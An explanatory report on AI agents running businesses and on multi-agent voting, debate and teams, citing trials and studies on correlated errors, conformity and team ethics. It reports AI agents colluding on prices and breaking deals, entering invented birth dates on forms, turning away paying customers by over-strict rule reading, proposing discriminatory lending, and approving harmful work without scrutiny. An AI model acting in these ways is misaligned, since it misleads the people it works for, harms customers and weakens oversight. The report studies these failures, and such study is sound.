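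A second version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 led in mid-2026, ahead of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in results shown at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026). The chart of balances had a scale that ended at $10,000. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best models reached roughly a sixth of that. Andon's estimate is not based on people playing the game.

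In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines on one simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A company whose pricing agent proposed a minimum price to real competitors could face serious legal trouble.

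Andon's latest trial used newer models and real money. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
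| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little: it read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Fable sold permit reports to builders and funeral programmes to families, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. It therefore paid for about 59 clicks per sale instead of 25. Neon asked for the least help, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms.

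Three days is very little time to find customers, so the losses alone prove little. The more useful result is that one agent ranked higher because it avoided decisions. A firm that judged its agents by short-term profit could also make the mistake of favoring those that avoid decisions.

### The people behind each business

| Trial | Ownership and money | Physical work | Checks and rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
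| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon set up the shop | Andon's and Anthropic's staff stocked the machines | A person confirmed purchases; employees stopped the onion contract and the security job |
| Luna's shop | Andon signed the lease, supplied $100,000 and employs the workers | Clerks serve customers and restock shelves | Andon's staff advise, and they prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
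| Mona's café | Andon supplied the budget of about $21,000 | Baristas make and serve everything | Baristas pointed out unusable supplies and changed the menu when bread ran out |
| 15 online businesses | Andon supplied $1,000 each and the platform | Little, since most sales were of documents | A person handled some tasks; Astra alone made 21 requests for help |

According to Fortune, Petersson describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", which is roughly true of what to stock and what to charge. Andon still decided whether the business should exist, how much it could lose and whether anyone lost a job. It also guarantees its San Francisco workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

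Andon also watched its agents more closely than most companies could. It said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its vending machine network was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand.

### From a small shop to an ordinary firm

Mona obtained permits and Luna hired staff, which proves that an agent can set up a small business with little help. The trials are much weaker evidence of how well agents manage one. Many cafés run by people lose money in their first year, and Andon did not open a second café with a human manager and the same budget, so nobody can tell how much of the café's loss is due to the agent, the location or the Stockholm coffee trade.

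The funding was also unusual. An owner whose café sold fewer than ten items on most days would soon have to replace the manager or close. Andon can keep going because it learns from failures and benefits from the coverage. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except as marketing for Andon. The survival of such a business is therefore weak evidence that it is viable.

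Publicity also attracts curious customers, who raise sales for a while, and others who come to trick the agent. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters tried much harder to get free goods than ordinary shoppers would, but they were doing it for fun. A professional fraudster who found the same weakness in a large retailer's refund agent would have more to gain and no reason to tell anyone.

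An established firm would also start with more than Luna and Mona had. It already has stock records, spending limits and rules about who approves what, and Claudius did better once it had some of these. But the firm may lack the many people who, in the trials, were close enough to the agent's work to notice when it made no sense. A barista stopped the plan to put eggs in the oven, and an employee who happened to know about onion futures stopped the contract. If an agent orders for 200 cafés through a central warehouse, the person who knows that one café has no stove may not hear about the eggs until they arrive.

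## Whether a vote among agents makes a decision reliable

In Anthropic's office shop, two agents running on the same model were both ready to go ahead with the illegal onion contract. A company could instead put each question to several agents separately, count their answers, and involve a person only when they disagree. Such a vote could take people out of most decisions, so it matters how often agents agree on a wrong answer. (Agents that read one another's answers can also talk each other into mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

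### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out these conditions and notes that correlated errors can erode or reverse the majority's advantage.

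Two agents' errors are independent only if each agent is no more or less likely to get a case wrong when the other does. Agents that never communicate can still fail to meet this condition if both learned the same false belief about sales tax from the same web pages.

Suppose the hypothetical factory asks five agents whether to pay a disputed invoice, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are wrong in

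10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 5.8%

of cases, compared with 20% for a single agent. Now suppose that in half of all cases something leads all five to the same answer, such as a misleading email from the supplier, and that this shared answer is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 12.9% of cases. Adding more agents could never bring the figure below 10%, because on the shared cases they all fail together.

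Correlation reduces the value of a unanimous vote even more. Suppose a manager initially thinks the invoice is as likely to be valid as not. An agent is four times as likely to vote to pay if the invoice is valid (80% against 20%), so one such vote moves the odds to 4 to 1. Five independent votes to pay move them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the five agents always vote the same way, the other four votes add nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

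| Cases in which all five share one outcome | Majority is wrong | Odds that a unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 34 to 1 |
| 50% | 12.9% | 5.6 to 1 |
| All | 20% | 4 to 1 |

With 5% of cases shared, the majority's error rate barely changes, but a unanimous vote loses most of its value as evidence. Five independent agents almost never all make the same mistake, so nearly every unanimous error comes from the shared cases. A firm that checks only the overall error rate could miss that unanimous votes have become weaker evidence.

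The reliability of a vote also depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains that if errors are independent and every agent is right with probability *p*, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). The odds that a three-to-two vote in the factory is right are therefore 4 to 1, the same as for a single agent.

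Statisticians summarize the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. When the factory's agents share half of their outcomes, ρ is 0.5 and the five agents count as about 1.7 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents count as only about ten.

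### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, ICML 2025) is the largest study of how far models share mistakes. It covers the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, averaged across pairs of models.

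The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a correlation of 0.6, because it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They would both fail on about four questions if their errors were independent, and on all 20 if their errors were perfectly correlated. In either case, they could pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both fail. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pay an invoice, two wrong agents always agree because there is only one wrong answer.

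The 60% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models guessing at random among them would match 33% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate there is only 13%. Models matched about twice as often as chance on Helm and three times as often on Hugging Face. Part of the excess may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but a company relying on a vote has the same problem whatever the cause.

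Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore be choosing the models whose remaining mistakes overlap most. Different brand names also don't guarantee different mistakes. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both erred on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between them.

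The researchers also tested hiring by having 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulating firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of people would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. In a further simulation that used human ratings of the applicants, firms hired the best people most reliably when they used the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their higher correlation.

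### Measurements on newer models

Most of the models in that study are now old, but the problem has persisted. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

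All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because people often disagree about such sentences and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a test with definite right answers.

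Approving or rejecting something is closer to what a company would ask of its agents. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 such votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Asking one model several times produced nearly identical judgements, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no benefit.

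Li and Hai estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying leanings of models from different families, before these become a yes or a no. For agents that are wrong in a third of cases, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors, close to Kohli's result. Under Li and Hai's formula, if each agent is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.6, even a majority vote among infinitely many agents would be wrong in about 14% of cases.

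*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini alone scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

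The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because the panel included some much weaker models, and the vote still beat 11 of the 15. Voting offers some protection to a company that doesn't know which model suits its work, but a company that has tested the models on its own cases may do better using only the one that performed best.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) measured agreement among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on live stock recommendations. Between February and November 2026, the three models separately advised on 24 large companies, most of them in technology. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation in a calm market, they unanimously advised buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters.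 Zhang excluded advice to hold, so these figures miss some disagreement. Unanimous advice to buy was right only seven to nine percentage points more often than the stocks rose overall. Agents that nearly always advise buying will nearly always agree, so their agreement is weak evidence about any particular stock.

### A claim of 3.4 errors in a million

Against this evidence, Patel, Surendira and colleagues argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* (January 2026) that voting can make cheap models reliable enough for critical business work. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. Their system breaks a job such as checking an invoice into small steps, has five agents carry out each step, groups the answers by meaning and picks the most common one. If the vote is contested, it adds agents, up to 13. The paper reports that agents which err on 5% of steps can together reach 3.4 errors per million,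 the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

Patel and colleagues know that errors may be correlated, and they give a formula for it:

(1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*

Here *p* is one agent's error rate, and *P* is the vote's error rate if all errors are independent. The calculation is the same as in the invoice example. With *p* at 5%, it gives the following results.

| Error correlation | Errors per million, 5 agents | Errors per million, 13 agents |
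|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,158 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,646 | 501 |
| 0.08 | 5,065 | 4,001 |
| 0.39 | 20,206 | 19,501 |
| 0.99 | 49,512 | 49,500 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, 13 agents have an error rate of 0.05%, nearly 150 times the target. Yet Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

The conclusion rests on an algebra error. Setting the formula equal to a target *T* and solving for the correlation gives ρ = (*T* − *P*)/(*p* − *P*). The paper instead gives the greatest tolerable correlation as (*p* − *T*)/(*p* − *P*), which equals 1 − ρ, so it mistakes the minimum independence the agents need for the maximum correlation they can have. Eleven agents miss the target even with no correlation, making about 5.8 errors per million, and another theorem in the paper requires 13. For 13 agents, the correct limit is a correlation of about 0.00005.

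Patel and colleagues put the error correlation between different model families at about 0.08 and describe it as well below the tolerable level. But by their own formula, that correlation would produce about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the target.

The headline figure also appears to be a calculation rather than a count of mistakes. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes that errors are independent. Lyzr would need to run about 880,000 steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than 3.4 per million.

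The design could still be useful, since at a correlation of 0.08, five agents would cut errors from 5% to about 0.5%. Increasing the number of agents from five to 13 would lower the rate only to 0.4%. Adding agents after a contested vote also doesn't help when the first five agree on the wrong answer, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a mistake that all the agents share.

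### Getting more from several agents

One easy way to improve a vote is to ask a question with many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that when the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win the most votes even if most agents are wrong. If the factory asks seven agents how much it owes, three may answer $5,150 while the other four give four different figures. If it asks only whether to pay the bill as sent, the four wrong agents all give the same answer and outvote the other three.

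Mixing model families is a more common suggestion, but the evidence for it is uneven. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), models checked attempts to prove an open mathematical problem. On three of 12 occasions, a Gemini model approved an attempt that a GPT model rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced three false solutions. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared ten panels of three models on 243 cases, and the two most accurate panels combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Kohli found that pairs of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, at about 0.44 against 0.39. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

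Using models from different families is clearly better than asking one model repeatedly, though the models are still far from independent. A company with several models from one family and few from others should also avoid giving the large family extra weight. *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests reducing each family to one vote before counting, since a large family whose models make similar errors is worth about one vote.

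Another way to combine answers is to have another model read them and write a final answer. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested this on 200 questions that require facts from several sources. The merging model was right 55.3% of the time when it read one answer, and 62.0% when it read answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5. It was right 58.7% of the time when it read one answer repeated three times, so about half of the gain came from repetition. With a panel of weaker models, accuracy fell from 45.2% with one answer to 41.5% with three.

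A company can also change how many approvals it requires. Li and Hai set each panel's threshold by the relative cost of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting, which cut the cost of errors by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the reduction came from considering the costs and the rest from modelling the correlation between agents. If paying a false invoice is much worse than delaying a valid one, the factory could require all five agents to approve. They would then pay 0.03% of false invoices if their errors were independent, but 10% if they shared half of their outcomes.

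Comparing the agents' reasoning can identify a correct answer that a majority vote would reject. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lines up each agent's steps, finds the points where they diverge, and has another model compare the evidence on each side. In the invoice example, it might find that three agents overlooked the agreed delivery charge and two did not. Averaged over four benchmarks, the system was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another.

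The audit also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on the first set. At those rates, it improves on voting only if there are more than about four correct minorities for every 100 correct majorities. The gains were smaller with stronger models, at between 0.4 and 0.7 points for the strongest one tested, and Yang and colleagues used small models throughout. An audit can do little when every agent makes the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to examine.

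Checks against outside facts do not have that weakness. In other tests, Kim gave the merging model the original documents as well as the agents' answers, and its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 47.2% to 65.7%. With the documents alone, the model scored 65.6%, so the agents' answers added almost nothing. On a second benchmark, it scored 91.0% with the documents alone but 80.7% when it also had the agents' answers. For the factory, checking the signed delivery note may be more useful than getting four more opinions on the supplier's email.

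*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies the same principle to statistical research. Its system accepts an agent's claim to have finished a task correctly only with evidence that another agent or a program can check, such as a reproduced result. If the check fails, the system stops. Agents' stated confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. In experiments reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), it did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

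### What a firm should measure first

Published correlations range from 0.08 to 0.96, depending on the task and the models, so a firm has to measure the correlation among its own agents. It can have each agent separately judge several hundred past decisions whose right answers it now knows, such as invoices that an audit later confirmed or rejected.

The most important result is how often the agents were wrong when they all agreed, because no person would review those cases. If they agree on 300 of 400 invoices and are wrong on nine of the 300, the error rate among unreviewed invoices would be 3%. The firm should compare that with the best single agent's error rate on the same 300 invoices. If the two rates are similar, the other agents add to the firm's costs but prevent few errors.

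The test also needs many invalid invoices. If 98% of the firm's invoices are valid, agents that approve everything will always agree and be right 98% of the time, but they will catch no invalid invoices. Li and Hai found that correlation can differ between good and bad cases, so the firm should measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items, and Kohli advises caution if it is less than half the number of agents. Rare unanimous errors take more items to find. Even if the agents make no mistakes in 300 unanimous decisions, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a firm that pays 100,000 invoices a year on unanimous votes, without human review, would make 1,000 mistakes a year. The firm should therefore keep sending a random sample of unanimous decisions to a person, and repeat the whole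 test whenever a supplier updates one of the models.

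## What happens when agents discuss and divide up a decision

Agents that vote separately cannot correct one another. If three of the hypothetical factory's five agents overlook an email about a $150 delivery charge, they outvote the two that read it. The factory could instead let all five read one another's reasoning before they decide, so that those two could point to the email. It could also give each agent its own job, such as reading the contract, checking the delivery record or approving the payment. If agents caught one another's mistakes, a company could safely involve people less. In experiments, however, agents that talk to each other often follow the majority, or compromise with the best-informed agent rather than accept its answer, and agents with separate jobs can lose sight of what the whole team is doing.

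### Following the majority

Researchers often study discussion among agents through a procedure called debate. Each agent answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again, usually for two or three rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's decision.

Agents may do better in later rounds because they get another try, so a fair test of discussion also needs agents that reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without access to each other's answers on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Each group consisted of three copies of the same small, downloadable model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B.

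For Qwen and Gemma, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the agents' first answers. The gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. But groups that debated were unanimously wrong more often than groups whose agents reconsidered alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

When three agents began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. This can be reasonable, since two agents are usually more likely to be right than one. But the initial majority was also the most common source of unanimous wrong answers, and a manager who sees three votes to pay an invoice cannot tell if one agent switched only to match the others.

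The agents' explanations may not reveal this either. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Of the Qwen agents that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one before writing any reasoning, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer while working alone. For Llama, the figures were 52% and 35%. Much of the reasoning that agents write after a discussion may therefore justify a choice they have already made.

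If a company involves people only when its agents disagree, losing that disagreement matters more than a point of accuracy. In a longer version of the experiment, with 12 rounds, 94% to 99% of groups that had first disagreed were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents reconsidered alone. Suppose the factory's agents first disagree about 100 invoices, and the manager sees only those still in dispute at the end. At these rates, the manager would see about 64 invoices if the agents reconsidered alone, but no more than six if they debated. Nobody would know which of the other invoices the agents had settled correctly. The factory could avoid this by recording each agent's answer before the discussion and sending the manager every case where those answers differ.

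Larger groups have the same problem. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of one small model on difficult arithmetic and on exam questions in subjects such as physics, econometrics and accounting. Agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In all six comparisons, across three models and two sets of questions, debate was less accurate than having each agent revise its answer alone, though two of the differences could have been due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

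Debate beat an agent's single first answer in four of the six comparisons. A company that tested debate only against one answer could therefore credit the discussion with a gain that came from the extra attempts.

The worst result in that study came on the arithmetic problems, where groups of Ministral-3-8B agents scored 48.3% when they worked alone but 20.7% when they debated. Conformity does not explain the drop, because agents with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' messages but adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time. They seem to have become confused rather than persuaded. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each explanation to about a paragraph before passing it on, which may have made the confusion worse.

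Developers can also increase conformity through the instructions they write. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had three different open models debate 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The instructions described the agents as highly receptive to one another's opinions in one condition and highly resistant in the other. The table shows the outcomes for questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

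| Outcome after debate | Resistant agents | Receptive agents |
|---|---|---|
| All agree on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| All agree on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Still divided | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Receptive agents reached the right consensus about twice as often as resistant agents, and a wrong one nearly three times as often. They were still more accurate overall, so making agents resistant would not solve the problem. But most developers would not tell agents to resist everything their colleagues say, so it is more useful to compare against agents that received no instructions about their relationships. Across two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship, positive instructions lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling the agents that their relationships were neutral lowered it in all 12. A company that adds a friendly line about teamwork to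 its agents' instructions should therefore test whether their decisions get worse.

### Compromising with an expert

Discussion should help most when one agent knows something the others do not. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an exercise psychologists use on human teams. Four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had the correct ranking and the experts' reasons for it, so the team only needed to follow its advice.

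The agent teams' rankings contained 79% more error than the expert agent's own. Telling the other agents which one was the expert did not help, and the teams' error was then 82% higher than the expert's. In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the teams' error was 56% higher when the agents were not told who the expert was and 59% higher when they were. Earlier studies found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

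The agents' messages suggest that they did worse because they compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one discussion, the expert explained that the crew did not need a portable heater because they would land on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more had significantly larger errors, while those that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert. The exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models and were small for their time.

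Compromise is reasonable when each agent has only a rough estimate, but not when one of them has found the answer. If one agent knows that the factory agreed to a $150 delivery charge and another believes it agreed to none, a compromise of $75 is wrong by both accounts.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. They report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but they define the best member as whichever agent was right on each question. The last column of the table shows this ideal.

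| Test | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | Discussion with expert named | Any member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
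| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

A company could reach the ideal in the last column only by knowing in advance which agent was right, so the best single model is a fairer standard. Teams trailed it by two points or less on four tests, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions, and by 10.5 points in mathematics. Discussion also beat a simple vote on all five tests, so the exchange between agents did improve their answers.

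Naming the expert helped much more here than in the Moon exercise. With the expert named, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which agents had answered it correctly. A company would have to rely on each agent's past record with similar cases. That could still help, because Batra and colleagues found that all three of their models gave more weight to a colleague's stated track record than to a professor's title. If one agent has been right about 95% of past delivery charges, the factory could tell the other agents, or let that agent decide those cases.

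### Twelve business tasks

Most companies that use several agents give them different jobs instead of having them all answer the same question. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the study mainly tested that company's models.

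Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Managers oversaw the work, specialists handled areas such as costs, and "interns" did narrow jobs such as searching the web. They communicated by email, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate the whole deliberation on its own.

The clients' requests covered bank lending, layoffs, hospital costs, painkiller sales, a car plant, export controls, an election campaign, the growth of a social media app, the valuation of an acquisition, and interest-free payment plans. In each area, American authorities had penalized real companies or individuals for misconduct, so the requests could lead an agent to recommend something harmful. Language models from several providers then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, with the ethics criteria adapted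 from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

In the other two tasks, a project manager agent divided up a software project among coding agents, which had to approve one another's work. One project was a system to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a system could save money by missing cases.

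With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents in both settings. In one request, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often refinanced or paid late, many of them poor or from minority groups. The single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed concentrating on areas where households earned less than $45,000 and keeping records to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

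Refusals like the single agent's receive the highest ethics score, but they explain only part of the difference between single agents and teams. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics, and 2.27 points of that gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist.

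The higher business scores are harder to interpret. Proposals lost points for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one and gained points for the most aggressive timetable, so the business and ethics scores were partly bound to move in opposite directions. The business score also did not measure profit. The banking task was based on a real lender, Countrywide, which paid $335 million to settle discrimination claims, a cost that a client would presumably count against the plan.

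### Why the reviewing agents did not stop it

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that dividing up the work had made additional agents less likely to notice a harmful proposal that a single agent had missed. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those working on financial projections or web searches did not consider the ethics of the plan, ignored the emails about it, and then stopped including the objectors in their messages. In other cases, agents added a cautious paragraph to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

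The coding agents had formal power to reject one another's work, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve it. In one project, an agent devised an article-selection method that favoured false stories and asked the agent responsible for rankings to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the new one without mentioning the conflict.

In another project, one agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation, while a second wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked false. The finished system recommended 44 false stories out of 50 and attracted 4.1 million simulated views, compared with 10 false stories and 2.7 million views for a single agent's system. This looks more like a misunderstanding between the agents than a decision to promote false stories for more views. The company running the website would have the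 same problem in either case, and a manager who looked only at the views would think the project had gone well.

As with Project Vend's chief-executive agent, adding a second agent to approve the work was not enough. The second agent is a useful check only if it looks for problems the first one missed. Rerunning the first agent's own tests adds little new information.

Shen and colleagues studied review by reading messages and did not run the same teams with and without reviewers, so review may have prevented some harm without closing the gap. They also tested 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents and various reporting lines. These changes had little effect compared with the agents' instructions, particularly how many agents had been told to ignore ethics. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by reorganizing its agents.

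### Did newer models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| Opus 4.5, consultancy | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Opus 4.1, sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 |
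| Opus 4.5, sepsis | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Opus 4.1, news | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Opus 4.5, news | +0.10 | −0.14 |

The ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and so did the teams' advantage on business goals. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. A few of the Opus 4.5 teams' proposals for the car plant and the election campaign scored very low on ethics, although the average was high. A company that finds a new model well behaved on its own should therefore also test it in a team, and look at the worst results as well as the average.

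Among the other models tested, the researchers report a large gap between single agents and teams for Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. With GPT-5-Mini, single agents often did better at the business task because team members failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. The finding therefore applies to some Claude models rather than to teams in general.

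The evidence on conformity is weaker for current systems because it comes mostly from models with ten billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even the strongest models in any of these experiments date from 2025, and companies can now use much better ones. Better models may recognize sound arguments more reliably, which would make discussion more useful, but they may also write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers. None of these studies shows which effect is larger.

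### When a team is worth having

A team's tendency to agree can help when its agents share a resource. In another experiment by Shen, Shang and colleagues, agents played fishermen who decided each month how much to catch from a common stock, which collapsed if they took too much. Agents with friendly instructions generally preserved the stock better than those with hostile ones. Purchasing agents that draw on one budget face a similar problem, because the money runs out if they don't coordinate. Agreement is less helpful with an invoice, because the agents can all agree on the wrong amount.

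Compromise can also protect a team from a bad member. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the discussion, but the team's result got only slightly worse. The other agents diluted the saboteur's advice much as they had diluted the expert's. Unless its agents can tell a saboteur from an expert, a company cannot easily get this protection without also diluting expert advice.

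Teams also tried a broader range of methods on the sepsis task than single agents, which usually approached it in the same way. This variety is more helpful when someone can test the results before using them, as an engineer can with software, than when a company makes a decision once and cannot easily check it.

### Designs that improve discussion

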